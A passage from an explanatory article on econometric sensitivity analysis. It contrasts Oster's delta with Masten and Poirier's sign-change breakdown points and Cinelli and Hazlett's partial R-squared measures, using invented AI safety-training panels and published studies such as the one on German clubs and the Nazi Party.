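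Choosing between −0.14 and 3.04 requires a further assumption, and the two that Oster discusses select different solutions here. The first is that the covariance between training and the recorded factors' contribution to the score has the same sign in the medium and long regressions. This covariance is −0.10 in the medium regression and −0.10 + 0.40B in the long regression, so B must be less than 0.25, which leaves only 3.04. The assumption also excludes every effect below 0.05, whatever delta is, so anyone who makes it about Panel A has already assumed that safety training does no harm. The second assumption is that the bias is fairly small, which favours −0.14, the solution nearest to the medium coefficient. Oster's software reports the nearest solution by default.

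Oster forms an interval from the nearest solution and the medium coefficient, and means it as the range of effects for deltas between 0 and 1. In Panel A it runs from −0.14 to 0.30. Masten and Poirier object that such an interval isn't that range, and Panel A is an extreme illustration. The effects that fit a delta between 0 and 1 are those from 0.30 to 3.04 and those of −0.14 or lower. The interval contains only two of these effects, its endpoints.

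A related mistake produces wrong breakdown points. Oster writes that for other values of delta, one can approximate the adjusted effect by multiplying the correction in the simple formula by delta. Some economists have apparently set this expression to zero and solved for delta. For Panel A, solving 0.30 + 0.30δ = 0 gives a delta of −1, which wrongly suggests that unrecorded factors could remove the effect only by working in the opposite direction from the recorded ones. The correct value is +2.63, and a delta of +0.75 is enough to reverse the effect. Masten and Poirier know of no formal result that justifies the approximation.

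Basu (2021), in *Bias-Adjusted Treatment Effects Under Equal Selection*, had already warned that the equation generally has two solutions at a delta of 1, and that conclusions can change sharply if delta differs slightly from 1. Basu advised economists to report the delta for a zero effect instead, without treating 1 as a benchmark. Panel A shows that this advice is not enough for someone worried about a harmful effect, because 2.63 is the correct delta for a zero effect but does not indicate the delta for an effect of −0.30.

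### Panel B: a control that lowers the estimate

With a single control, the formula for delta becomes shorter. For Panel B it is

δ(B) = B(0.45 + 0.75B) / (0.081 + 0.75B²)

A zero effect requires a delta of 0.2025 / 0.1485 = 1.36. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance in safety training that release date and the unrecorded factor would together predict.

| True effect | Delta | Share of the variance in training predicted |
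|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 42.3% |
| 0 | 1.36 | 59.1% |
| −0.30 | 1.54 | 82.7% |
| −1.00 | 1.37 | 95.5% |
| −3.00 | 1.17 | 99.3% |
| −10.00 | 1.06 | 99.9% |
| −100.00 | 1.01 | 99.999% |

As most people would expect, delta rises as the estimated effect shrinks to zero, and it keeps rising until the effect is about −0.25. Beyond that, as the effect becomes more negative, delta falls towards 1 without reaching it. The sign-change breakdown point is still exactly 1 because it is defined as the infimum of the deltas that give a zero or reversed effect, which is the greatest number that none of those deltas falls below.

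The simple formula works in this panel because its extra condition always holds with one control. It gives 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.081 / 0.0675 = 0.12, as in the first row. The quadratic equation also has a second solution, but an effect of 0.90 would make the long coefficient on release date zero. Masten and Poirier exclude this solution because delta compares unrecorded factors with recorded ones that contribute to the score, so it has no meaning when that coefficient is zero.

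Even here, 0.12 is the single answer when delta is exactly 1, but a slightly different delta adds a second. At a delta of 0.99, the possible effects are 0.12 and 60.5. At 1.01, they are 0.12 and −59.5. A graph of the possible effects against delta has a vertical asymptote at 1, meaning that one of the effects grows in size without limit as delta approaches 1. The same thing happens in real data. Masten and Poirier recalculated estimates from Gregg's 2020 study of factories in imperial Russia, including one of 0.495 for the relationship between incorporation and the logarithm of revenue per worker. At a delta of 1, the adjusted values were 0.412 and 197. At 1.01, they were 0.411, 67.1 and −99.8.

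An effect of −59.5 standard deviations is implausible for a safety test. In Panel B, a reversed effect has a smaller delta than a zero effect only if it is below −1.05, where the bias is more than 4.5 times the estimate. A researcher willing to rule out a bias that large, which Masten and Poirier call a magnitude restriction, could truthfully report a sign-change breakdown point of 1.36. The same reasoning would not work for Panel A, where the long R-squared is 1, because the bias needed to produce an effect of −0.30 there is only twice the estimate.

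### Why the sign-change breakdown point never exceeds 1

Masten and Poirier's main result, Theorem 2, is that the sign-change breakdown point is at most 1. This holds for any data that satisfy the method's assumptions, as long as the short and medium coefficients differ, and for any long R-squared above the medium one. A researcher who requires a breakdown point above 1 can therefore never establish the sign of an effect with delta alone.

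In the formula for delta, the terms with B³ outweigh all the others when B is very large, whether positive or negative. The numerator and denominator each have one such term, vpB³, so delta approaches 1. If the medium coefficient is positive, a large positive B means a very negative true effect. Reversed effects therefore exist with deltas arbitrarily close to 1, so the smallest delta that permits a reversal can't be greater than 1.

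The last column of Panel B's table shows what kind of unrecorded factor could produce an enormous bias. For an effect of −10, release date and the unrecorded factor would together have to predict 99.9% of the variance in safety training (near-collinearity). Models with the same release date and the same value of the unrecorded factor would then have almost exactly the same amount of training, so the long regression would have almost no differences in training from which to estimate the effect.

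Masten and Poirier explain in three steps why near-collinearity goes together with a delta near 1, and Panel B supplies numbers for each step.

1. The long coefficients become very large and offset one another. At a true effect of −10, the coefficient on release date is 5.45 and the one on the unrecorded factor is 8.92. The predicted scores nevertheless vary no more than the long R-squared of 0.351 allows, because models with more training also have higher values of the other two variables.
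2. Selection on the unrecorded factor becomes weak. It is the coefficient from regressing training on the points that this factor adds, and if each unit of the factor adds more points, each point goes with less additional training. In Panel B it drops from 1.52 at a zero effect to 0.097 at −10.
3. Selection on the recorded factor becomes weak for the same reason and at the same rate. It drops from 1.11 to 0.092. The ratio of the two is 1.06, and it gets closer to 1 as the coefficients grow.

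Masten and Poirier prove in their appendix that, with the long R-squared fixed, the effect grows without limit and delta approaches 1 if and only if training approaches a perfect linear combination of the recorded and unrecorded factors.

How worrying this is depends on how closely developers' other choices could track safety training. In a small collection of models from two or three companies, they might track it very closely, since a company may introduce a new training method, new data and a new architecture in the same release. With hundreds of models from many developers, it is much harder to imagine a set of factors that predicts 99% of the variation in safety training. Delta does not distinguish between these situations. Other sensitivity measures, including the one by Cinelli and Hazlett, explicitly limit how much of the variation in safety training the recorded and unrecorded factors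 can explain, and with those measures the two breakdown points are equal.

Near-collinearity does not explain the reversal in Panel A, however. For a true effect of −0.30 there, the recorded and unrecorded factors would need to predict only 54% of the variance in training, compared with 44% for a zero effect. The asymptote guarantees that the sign-change breakdown point is at most 1, but ordinary hidden factors can put it well below 1.

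### Which way the controls move the estimate

The two panels differ in the direction in which the controls moved the coefficient, and this turns out to settle whether the sign-change breakdown point is below 1 or equal to it. Masten and Poirier's proof of Theorem 2 contains the first half of the argument: for a very large positive B, delta minus 1 has the same sign as c. The rest is not in their paper, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. Subtracting 1 from the formula for delta makes the cubic terms cancel and leaves

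δ(B) − 1 = [vcB² + (va − pD)B − cD] / [(c + pB)(D + vB²)]

Take a positive medium coefficient, so that zero and reversed effects are the ones where B is at least as large as that coefficient.

*If the controls raise the estimate*, c is negative. The term vcB² eventually outweighs the rest of the numerator and makes it negative, while the denominator is positive for any B above −c/p. Delta is then between 0 and 1 for all sufficiently negative effects, so the sign-change breakdown point is strictly below 1, as in Panel A, no matter how large the explain-away breakdown point is.

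*If the controls lower the estimate*, c is positive and so is the denominator for every positive B. The numerator is a quadratic that opens upwards and has the negative value −cD at B = 0, so it crosses zero exactly once among positive values of B. Delta is below 1 before the crossing and above 1 after it. In Panel B the crossing is at B = 0.18, where the effect is 0.12. If the explain-away breakdown point is above 1, the crossing comes before the effect reaches zero, so delta exceeds 1 for every reversed effect. Delta also approaches 1 as the reversed effect grows, so the sign-change breakdown point is exactly 1.

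If the controls lower the estimate but the explain-away point is below 1, the sign-change point can't be higher than that, because reaching zero counts as a change of sign. In Panel B, for example, both points would be 0.25 if the long R-squared were 1 instead of 0.351. For a negative medium coefficient, the same rule holds with the signs reversed. The result depends on whether the controls move the coefficient away from zero or towards it from further out.

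Masten and Poirier's reanalyses of articles from the *American Economic Review* include results of both types. One reanalysis covers Dippel and Heblich's article on leadership in the American Civil War. With the article's main set of controls, a matched sample had an explain-away point of 1.71 and a sign-change point of exactly 1, like Panel B. Limiting the bias to ten times the estimate raised the sign-change point to 1.71. In the full sample, which failed the usual test, both points were 0.52.

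Another article, by Squicciarini, is about religion and economic development in nineteenth-century France. Its two results had explain-away points of 9.10 and 4.07 but sign-change points of 0.998 and 0.997. By the rule above, the controls must have moved the estimates away from zero. The sign-change points are so close to 1 that, in practice, the results resemble Panel B more than Panel A. Limiting the bias to ten times the estimate raised the sign-change points to 1.37 and 1.07.

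Masten and Poirier examined 29 published regressions, from 11 papers, that pass the usual test with Oster's multiplier for the long R-squared, and most had a sign-change point of exactly 1. When they set the long R-squared to 1 instead, only 11 regressions passed, and more than half of these had a sign-change point below 1, with a median of 0.88. If a coefficient grows when controls enter the regression, some reversed effect is guaranteed to be possible at a delta below 1, though researchers tend to read such growth as evidence that the remaining bias works against their finding. Such a coefficient therefore deserves a closer look, especially if the controls explain little of the variation in scores.

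## The published test case: social clubs and the Nazi Party

Masten and Poirier's main example is a coefficient that grew in this way. It comes from *Bowling for Fascism*, a 2017 article by the economists Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, who argued that dense networks of clubs and associations helped the Nazi Party to grow in Germany. Social scientists usually expect such networks to be good for a country. Satyanath and colleagues used Oster's delta to argue that omitted factors were unlikely to account for their result.

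### The study and its claim of robustness

The data cover 229 German towns and cities and 22,127 associations. The outcome measures how many residents joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, and the treatment is the number of associations per 1,000 inhabitants. Satyanath and colleagues ran the analysis for all associations, for military ones such as veterans' clubs, and for civic ones such as chess, music, hiking and animal-breeding clubs. The civic clubs matter most for their argument because, if only veterans' clubs had an effect, the explanation might just be that militarists joined a militarist party.

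Every regression controls for population and for the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers. The medium regression adds twelve controls, including unemployment, tax payments, votes for other parties and Hitler's speeches in 1932. Several of the twelve date from 1932 or 1933, so club life or earlier Nazi recruitment could have affected them.

| Associations counted | Short coefficient | Medium coefficient | With state fixed effects as well |
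|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.087 |
| Civic | 0.429 | 0.441 | 0.284 |
| Military | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.613 |

State fixed effects, which restrict the comparison to towns in the same German state, halve the coefficient for all associations. But Satyanath and colleagues left them out of their sensitivity analysis and compared unrecorded factors only with the twelve extra controls, which raise all three coefficients slightly.

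Satyanath and colleagues reported a delta below zero for all three kinds of association but did not give the values. They took the negative sign to mean that unrecorded factors had made the clubs' effect look too small. They concluded that selection on unrecorded factors would have to be "substantially stronger" than selection on recorded ones to overturn the main result.

Masten and Poirier traced the negative values to the same faulty approximation that gave −1 for Panel A. Their figures imply that it gives a delta of about −0.48 for all associations, where the correct value is −32.0. The correct values for civic and military associations are positive, at 0.99 and 1.42. The civic result, the most important of the three, therefore falls just below the usual cutoff of 1.

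### A reversed effect at a delta of 0.586

These corrected values assume a long R-squared of 1. On the same assumption, the sign-change breakdown point for all associations is 0.586, compared with 32 for the explain-away point, which is the usual measure. An unrecorded factor would need 32 times the selection of the recorded ones to explain the result away, but one with little more than half their selection could reverse it. Masten and Poirier's results for different limits on the bias place the reversed effect between −0.17 and −0.34. These values are not extreme, at one to two times the size of the original estimate, and would mean that clubs slowed the party's growth.

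As in Panel A, delta is large at an effect of zero because selection on the recorded factors is close to zero there. In the German data, this selection reaches zero at an effect slightly below zero, and delta is only 1 at an effect of −0.0855.

The next table shows which effects fit the data for all associations under different assumptions about delta, again with a long R-squared of 1.

| Assumed delta | Effects that fit the data |
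|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | −18.66, −0.087 and 1.74 |
| 1 | −0.086 and 1.89 |
| 1.01 | −0.084, 2.13 and 15.64 |
| Anything from −1 to 1 | −0.086 or lower, and 0.043 to 1.89 |
| Anything from −1.05 to 1.05 | −0.080 or lower, and 0.042 or higher |

When delta moves from 0.99 to 1.01, an effect of −18.66 disappears and one of 15.64 appears, while the other two effects change much less. More strangely, the last two rows show that an effect of −1,000 is compatible with a delta between −1 and 1, but an effect of exactly zero is not.

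Satyanath and colleagues did not report an adjusted estimate. Had they used the simple formula at a delta of 1, they would have got 0.532, three times the medium coefficient, and might have concluded that omitted factors were hiding most of the effect. The general result has only two solutions, −0.086 and 1.89. Oster's two ways of choosing between them disagree, as they did in Panel A. Her assumption about the sign of a covariance selects 1.89, while choosing the solution nearest to the medium coefficient gives −0.086. A defender of the study could reply that −0.086 is close to zero and perhaps not statistically distinguishable from it.

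### Limiting the size of the bias

An effect of −18.66 is over a hundred times the size of the original estimate, and hardly anyone would take it seriously. Masten and Poirier propose ruling out such values openly, with a magnitude limit. The researcher names a number M and assumes that the omitted variable bias is no larger than M in either direction:

|β_med − β_long| ≤ M

In their example, the estimated effect of a year of schooling on log earnings is 0.1. Setting M to 1 allows true effects from −0.9 to 1.1, a range that contains most published estimates. M is ten times the estimate here, and it's often convenient to express M as a multiple of the estimate. The multiple has to be greater than 1, because at 1 the allowed effects run from zero to twice the estimate, and the researcher would be assuming the sign that the analysis is supposed to test.

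This table gives the breakdown points for all three kinds of association. The explain-away points are absolute values. In the last three columns, the bias is limited to ten, three and two times the medium coefficient.

| Associations | Long R-squared | Explain-away point | Sign-change point, no limit | Limit of 10 | Limit of 3 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 32.0 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.676 |
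| All | 1.3 × medium | 331.5 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 1.476 | 2.829 |
| Civic | 1 | 0.99 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Civic | 1.3 × medium | 9.78 | 0.994 | 1.036 | 1.806 | 2.986 |
| Military | 1 | 1.42 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.977 |
| Military | 1.3 × medium | 10.65 | 0.993 | 1.035 | 1.821 | 3.058 |

With a long R-squared of 1, limiting the size of the bias makes very little difference. For all associations, the effect that fits a delta of 0.586 implies a bias between two and three times the estimate, so only the strictest limit excludes it, and that limit raises the sign-change point only to 0.676. With Oster's multiplier of 1.3, the reversed effects that fit a small delta are much more extreme. A limit of ten leaves all the sign-change points close to 1, but a limit of three raises them to between about 1.5 and 1.8.

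Whether the study passes therefore depends mostly on the long R-squared. The two explain-away points for all associations imply a medium R-squared below 0.25 (this follows from the formula for delta, though Masten and Poirier don't mention it). Setting the long R-squared to 1 means assuming that unrecorded factors explain more than three quarters of the variation in party entry, which leaves nothing for chance or for errors in the membership data. Using the multiplier of 1.3 means assuming that unrecorded factors add less than 0.08 to R-squared. That may be too little for a study of German towns in the 1920s, especially as state fixed effects alone halve the main coefficient. The true value is probably between these two, but the table doesn't give results for any value in between.

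The claim about civic clubs looks weaker than Satyanath and colleagues thought. They wrote that the clubs' importance was "never in doubt" in the sensitivity analysis. With a long R-squared of 1, the civic result has a lower sign-change point than the military result at every limit. With the multiplier of 1.3, the two points are nearly equal.

If the bias in the invented Panel A is at most twice the estimate, the true effect can lie between −0.30 and 0.90, and the sign-change breakdown point is 0.75.

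In a study of AI models, the test's scale can provide a first limit on how far the estimate is too high. Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100 and the medium regression puts heavily trained models 12 points ahead of lightly trained ones. The true effect can't be below −100, so the estimate can be at most 112 points too high, or just over nine times its own size. A stricter limit has to be justified, for example with experiments that measured how much a change in training data can move the same score.

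Some published findings hold up well under such limits. Squicciarini's study of religion and development in France is one of them, even with a long R-squared of 1. Limiting the bias to three times the estimate raises the study's two sign-change points from just under 1 to 3.45 and 1.83.

### The dispute over extreme solutions

Oster wrote that choosing the solution nearest to the medium coefficient is appropriate if the researcher is willing to assume that the bias is "fairly small". De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2019), in *Comments on “Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability”*, objected that there is no reason to believe in advance that the true bias is the smallest one. Masten and Poirier agree, since all the solutions fit the data and the method's assumptions equally well.

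Oster's position is reasonable for the most extreme values, and Masten and Poirier describe their magnitude limit as a formal version of her remark about small bias. They disagree with her about whether the researcher must say how small. The size of the bias implied by the nearest solution varies between data sets. At a delta of 1, it is 1.5 times the estimate in the German data, but it might be 50 times the estimate in another data set. If the researcher states a limit of three, a reader who disagrees can check what happens at five.

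Reporting only the nearest solution at one value of delta can also hide moderate effects that are consistent with other values. In the study of Russian factories, Gregg compared adjusted estimates with the original ones to judge the direction of the bias. For machine power per worker, the original estimate was 0.250 and the nearest solution at a delta of 1 was 0.953, which suggested that the original was too low. Masten and Poirier allowed every delta from −1 to 1. The effects consistent with that range ran from −0.301 to 0.953, apart from some very large negative values. The bias could therefore have gone in either direction, and the effect could have been negative.

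Oster's sign assumption can guarantee a single answer at a delta of 1, although Basu goes further than the other critics and says it can't. Basu looks for the conditions under which the quadratic equation has only one root, whereas Oster's assumption works by excluding one of two roots, as it does in Panel A. Basu's numerical illustration of the jump around 1 is also faulty, because it gives the treatment a total variance of 0.209 but a variance of 0.401 after removing what the controls predict, which is impossible. The German data show that the jump itself is real.

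Oster doesn't seem to have published a reply to any of these critics. Masten and Poirier's article appeared in the *American Economic Review* on 1 July 2026, according to Duke University's *Scholarly Works* pages, so there has been little time for a formal reply.

### Breakdown points in 58 papers

The German study could be atypical, so Masten and Poirier calculated both breakdown points for two larger collections of published regressions. The first came from recent papers in the five leading economics journals that applied Oster's method. They found 23 such papers and could replicate 12, which contained 194 regressions in total. Many of these were near-duplicates, so they selected 34 by hand. The second collection, which Oster had assembled, has 141 regressions from 55 papers published between 2008 and 2013, before her method existed.

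Masten and Poirier then kept only the regressions that pass the usual test, an explain-away point of at least 1. With the multiplier of 1.3, this leaves 58 papers, 11 from the first collection and 47 from the second. The sign-change points in the table assume that the bias is at most ten times the estimate. Without a limit on the bias, no sign-change point can exceed 1.

| Collection | Long R-squared | Regressions | Explain-away point, median | Explain-away point, 90th percentile | Sign-change point, median | Sign-change point, 90th percentile |
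|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers | 1.3 × medium | 29 | 2.46 | 13.22 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Recent papers | 1 | 11 | 1.90 | 8.82 | 0.88 | 1.37 |
| Oster's papers | 1.3 × medium | 111 | 9.0 | 74.1 | 2.21 | 31.5 |
| Oster's papers | 1 | 58 | 2.93 | 24.1 | 1.79 | 5.24 |

The gap is widest among the results that look most secure. In the recent papers, with the multiplier of 1.3, the 90th percentile falls from 13.22 to 1.66. An author who reports a delta of 13 as evidence that the sign is safe may be overstating its robustness several-fold.

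Masten and Poirier also asked how strict the magnitude limit must be before a paper's explain-away point correctly answers the question about signs. In both collections, and with both choices of long R-squared, the limit must equal the estimate for more than half the regressions. For those regressions, the usual reading of delta is valid only if the researcher already knows the sign. For the regression at the 75th percentile, the limit ranges from 1.3 to 13.8 times the estimate, depending on the collection and the long R-squared.

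Their appendix covers a less demanding requirement, that the sign-change point be at least 1.05, or at least the explain-away point if that is lower. The median regression among the recent papers, with the multiplier of 1.3, meets this requirement if we assume that the bias is no more than 25 times the estimate. For the median regression in Oster's collection, the limit is 71 times. Few people would object to either assumption. Most of these results can therefore clear the conventional cutoff with only a weak limit on the bias, while supporting the much larger published deltas usually requires a strict one. With a long R-squared of 1, the limits must be stricter for the recent papers. The median regression then requires a limit of 4.5, and a quarter of the regressions require about 1.2 or less, though this group contains only 11.

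### How papers word their claims, and what they could report instead

Published claims are often unclear about which breakdown point they describe. In Masten and Poirier's survey, some papers that calculated the delta for a zero effect correctly described it as the selection needed "to fully explain away the coefficient". Another referred to the selection needed "to drive the results observed", which could mean a zero effect or a reversed one. Satyanath and colleagues were similarly ambiguous when they wrote of their main result being "overturned". No paper in the survey reported a sign-change point.

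Most of the papers also tried very few values for their assumptions. Of the 14 that reported a delta for a zero effect, only three used more than one long R-squared. Of the 13 that reported adjusted estimates, two used more than one delta.

Masten and Poirier mainly recommend publishing a graph. Its horizontal axis shows the largest size of delta that the researcher allows, and above each value the graph marks every effect that is consistent with some delta up to that size. Two horizontal lines can show the magnitude limit. For the German data with a long R-squared of 1, the graph would include negative effects once the allowed size of delta reaches 0.586, but it would not include zero until the allowed size reaches 32.

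They suggest reporting one of two summaries in the text of a paper, along with the magnitude limit, the reasons for choosing it and the long R-squared. They illustrate both summaries with the figures for all associations, using the multiplier of 1.3 and a magnitude limit of 0.34, which is twice the estimate. The first summary is that the effect lies between 0.16 and 0.19 if selection on unrecorded factors is no stronger than selection on recorded ones. The second is that selection on unrecorded factors would have to be at least 2.83 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to change the effect's sign.

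Either sentence could mislead on its own. With the same limit but a long R-squared of 1, the figure of 2.83 falls to 0.676. Masten and Poirier therefore advise researchers to try several values of both the limit and the long R-squared, and to include the graph at least in an appendix.

Their free module for the statistics program Stata, regsensitivity, calculates the sign-change points and draws the graphs. Oster's package, psacalc, does not calculate them. Anyone with a table of AI models, their safety scores and their recorded characteristics could calculate the inputs that regsensitivity needs.

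The published breakdown points above are point estimates without confidence intervals. Masten and Poirier did not study sampling error in detail, but they expect it to widen the gap between the two breakdown points, because sign-change points usually lie close to the asymptote at 1. A panel of thirty AI models would probably have much more sampling error than a study of 229 towns.

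## The same example measured by explained variance

In the invented Panel A, with a long R-squared of 1, an unrecorded factor with a delta of 0.68 can make the estimated effect of safety training +0.30 when the true effect is −0.60. This factor has to explain 40% of the variation in safety training that capability and recency leave unexplained, even though the usual reading of delta makes it weaker than the recorded factors. A factor that brings the true effect only to zero has a delta of 2.63 but has to explain just 7% of that variation. A small delta therefore doesn't mean a weak confounder. Several rival measures rank the first factor as the stronger of the two, as most people would expect.

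### A ratio of ratios

Suppose there is one recorded factor and one unrecorded factor, uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1. Let π1 and π2 be their coefficients in a regression that predicts safety training from both, and let γ1 and γ2 be their coefficients in the long regression, which predicts the score. The definition of delta then simplifies to

δ = (π2 / π1) ÷ (γ2 / γ1)

The first ratio compares the two factors' links with training, and the second compares their links with the score. In Masten and Poirier's example, the unrecorded factor is ten times as strong as the recorded one in both respects, so both ratios are 10 and delta is 1. Delta is still 1 if the unrecorded factor is only a tenth as strong in both. Cinelli and Hazlett, who first made this criticism, use an unrecorded factor with half the coefficients of the recorded one, and therefore a quarter of its explained variance.

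The same delta can accompany very different amounts of bias. In another invented data set, safety training has no effect on the score. The recorded factor has a coefficient of 0.05 for both training and score, and the unrecorded one has 0.5 for both, so the recorded factor explains 0.25% of the variance in training and the unrecorded one 25%. Delta is 1, and the medium regression gives a safety-training effect of 0.25, all of it bias. If the unrecorded coefficients were 0.005 instead, delta would still be 1, but the bias would be 0.000025.

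The second input to Oster's method, the long R-squared, does distinguish the two cases. With the strong factor, the medium R-squared is 0.065 and the long R-squared is 0.25. An analyst who knew these values would correctly find that a delta of 1 removes the effect. But an analyst using the multiplier of 1.3 would assume a long R-squared of 0.085 and calculate that removing the effect takes a delta of 3.0. That delta would easily pass the usual test, even though the training has no effect.

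Researchers also misdescribe delta as a ratio of correlations. Cinelli and Hazlett quote a study by Jakiela and Ozier on grammatical gender and women's employment, which reported that unobserved country characteristics would have to be 1.44 times more correlated with the treatment than the observed ones. In Panel A, the unrecorded factor that produces the delta of 2.63 has a correlation of 0.20 with safety training, while the best prediction from both controls has a correlation of 0.63. The unrecorded factor is therefore about a third as correlated with training as the recorded ones are, not 2.63 times as correlated.

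### Capability and data that move together

Another weakness of Oster's method is its assumption that recorded and unrecorded factors are uncorrelated. The standard example in economics is a regression of wages on education that controls for parents' education but not for ability. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, point out that Oster's method assumes here that a person's ability is uncorrelated with their parents' education. For AI models, the equivalent assumption is that capability is uncorrelated with the quality of the training data. This is hard to believe, since better data is one way developers make models more capable.

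Oster's remedy, redefining the unrecorded factor, makes delta depend on this unknown correlation. If the correlation is ρ, the redefined delta is

δ = [π2 / (π1 + ρ·π2)] ÷ [γ2 / (γ1 + ρ·γ2)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability has a coefficient of 0.1 for training and 0.3 for the score, while data quality has a coefficient of 0.4 for both. Delta is 3 if capability and data quality are uncorrelated, 1.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and 11 if it is −0.2, even though data quality has the same coefficients in all three cases.

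### Whether a long R-squared of 1 is cautious

Masten and Poirier say that a long R-squared of 1 isn't always the most cautious choice, though researchers often treat it as such, because the explain-away breakdown point does not necessarily fall as the long R-squared rises. They credit this point to Basu, in *Bounds for Bias-Adjusted Treatment Effect in Linear Econometric Models*.

Taken literally, this conflicts with their Theorem 1. Under that theorem, a higher long R-squared makes delta smaller in absolute value for every candidate effect, so neither breakdown point can rise with the long R-squared. A negative delta, like the one in the German data, does rise numerically, because it moves towards zero.

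The warning matters more for adjusted estimates. When controls raise the coefficient, the simple formula raises it further, and a higher long R-squared makes the increase larger. For Panel A, the formula gives 0.335 with the multiplier of 1.3 and 0.60 with a long R-squared of 1. A researcher who chose 1 out of caution would report almost twice the effect. Basu proposes calculating the possible biases over a region of values for delta and the long R-squared, so that the answer doesn't depend on one pair of values.

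### Bias in terms of explained variance

Another approach is to describe the confounder's strength directly, without dividing it by the strength of the recorded factors. *Quantifying Sensitivity to Selection on Unobservables* (Frank, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic factor might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, such a factor would have to predict lung cancer almost perfectly and be about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Readers could then judge whether any gene was likely to meet those conditions.

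Cinelli and Hazlett do something similar for linear regression, using two partial R-squared values. A partial R-squared is the share of the variance left over by the other variables that one further variable explains. Here the two values are:

- R²_X, the share of the variation in safety training left over by the recorded controls that the unrecorded factor explains.
- R²_Y, the share of the variation in scores left over by training and the recorded controls that the unrecorded factor explains.

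Their formula for the size of the bias is

|B| = √[R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X)] × sd(leftover score) / sd(leftover training)

where sd is the standard deviation. It is the earlier product of impact and imbalance in different units. The two standard deviations come from the data, so the analyst has to supply only the two shares. They play unequal roles. R²_Y can multiply the rest by 1 at most, while R²_X / (1 − R²_X) grows without limit as the unrecorded factor comes to explain all the leftover variation in training.

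The formula doesn't require uncorrelated controls, because both shares are shares of the variance that the controls leave unexplained. It also covers several confounders at once, including ones with nonlinear effects. A group of confounders can't cause more bias than a single confounder with the same two shares.

The robustness value summarises the formula in one number. It is the value that both shares must reach for the true effect to be zero. To calculate it, let f² be the variance in scores that safety training explains beyond the controls, divided by the variance that remains unexplained:

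robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

In a published regression, f is the coefficient's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). A reader can therefore calculate the robustness value from an ordinary table, but cannot calculate delta that way.

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with survey data from Darfur, in western Sudan. People whom attackers had physically harmed scored 0.097 higher on support for peace, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robustness value is 13.9%. To judge this figure, they compare the unrecorded factors with gender, which attackers could see and which strongly influenced whom they targeted. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes but only 1% in exposure to violence, and would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A confounder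 three times as strong would reduce it to 32% and make it statistically insignificant, but would not reverse it.

### The two panels on the new scale

Recalculating the invented panels takes one rearrangement. Assuming a long R-squared fixes R²_Y, which is the extra R-squared of the long regression divided by the share that the medium regression left unexplained. The bias formula then gives the share of leftover variation in training that the unrecorded factor must explain to produce a bias of B:

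R²_X = vB² / (D + vB²)

As before, v is the variance of training that the recorded controls leave unexplained. For a zero effect in Panel A, B is 0.30 and R²_X is 0.054 / 0.774, or 7%. The table gives this share next to delta.

| Panel | Assumed long R-squared | True effect | Delta | Leftover variation in training explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.63 | 7% |
| A | 1 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 23% |
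| A | 1 | −0.60 | 0.68 | 40% |
| A | 1.3 × medium | 0 | 14.7 | 39% |
| A | 1.3 × medium | −0.30 | 2.35 | 72% |
| B | 1.3 × medium | 0 | 1.36 | 45% |
| B | 1.3 × medium | −0.30 | 1.54 | 77% |
| B | 1.3 × medium | −2.70 | 1.19 | 98.8% |

In Panel A, delta falls from one row to the next while the explained share rises. Measured by explained share, the factor that reverses the effect has to be more than three times as strong as the one that removes it. In Panel B, an effect of −2.70 needs a slightly smaller delta than a zero effect, but the unrecorded factor has to explain almost all the variation in safety training that release date doesn't.

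The new scale also changes which panel looks more robust. With the multiplier of 1.3, the explain-away points are 14.7 for Panel A and 1.36 for Panel B, so A appears more than ten times as robust. The robustness values are 24% for A and 26% for B. The panels differ little in robustness because the medium coefficient is 0.30 in both and safety training explains a similar share of the remaining variation in scores. Panel A's delta is far higher because its two controls nearly cancel at a zero effect.

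Panel A's estimate is not especially robust, either. If unrecorded factors explain all the remaining variation in scores, explaining 7% of the remaining variation in training is enough to remove the effect. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting this worst-case figure next to the robustness value. It always equals the partial R-squared of the treatment with the outcome, which is 8.5% for Panel B.

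These figures assume unlimited data. A second version of the robustness value gives the confounder strength at which the estimate would stop being statistically significant. If Panel A had 200 models, this version would be about 12%, half the original value. With 30 models it would be zero, because the estimate wouldn't be significant even without a confounder.

### Why zero and reversal coincide

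With the long R-squared fixed, only R²_X / (1 − R²_X) varies in the bias formula. This ratio rises smoothly from zero as R²_X rises, so the bias does too. With an estimate of 0.30, the effect is zero when the bias equals 0.30 and negative when the bias is larger. A factor that reverses the effect must therefore explain more of the leftover variation in training than one that reduces it to zero. The explain-away and sign-change breakdown points are both 7% for Panel A with a long R-squared of 1, and both 45% for Panel B with the multiplier of 1.3.

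Delta behaves differently because it depends on the recorded factors' long coefficients, which change with the bias. The partial R-squared formula uses only the amount of variation that the recorded factors leave unexplained, along with the confounder's own partial R-squared values. That amount is known from the data and stays the same whatever the true effect is.

This also means the analyst doesn't need a magnitude limit to exclude absurd effects. Assuming that unrecorded factors explain at most half of the leftover variation in training already limits the bias. In Panel B, with the multiplier of 1.3, the bias is at most 0.33 under this assumption, so the true effect can't be below −0.03.

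### A measure that allows correlated controls

Many researchers find it natural to compare unrecorded factors with recorded ones, as delta does, and would like to keep doing so. Diegert and colleagues offer a method that makes this comparison without assuming that the two kinds of factor are uncorrelated. It takes up to three inputs.

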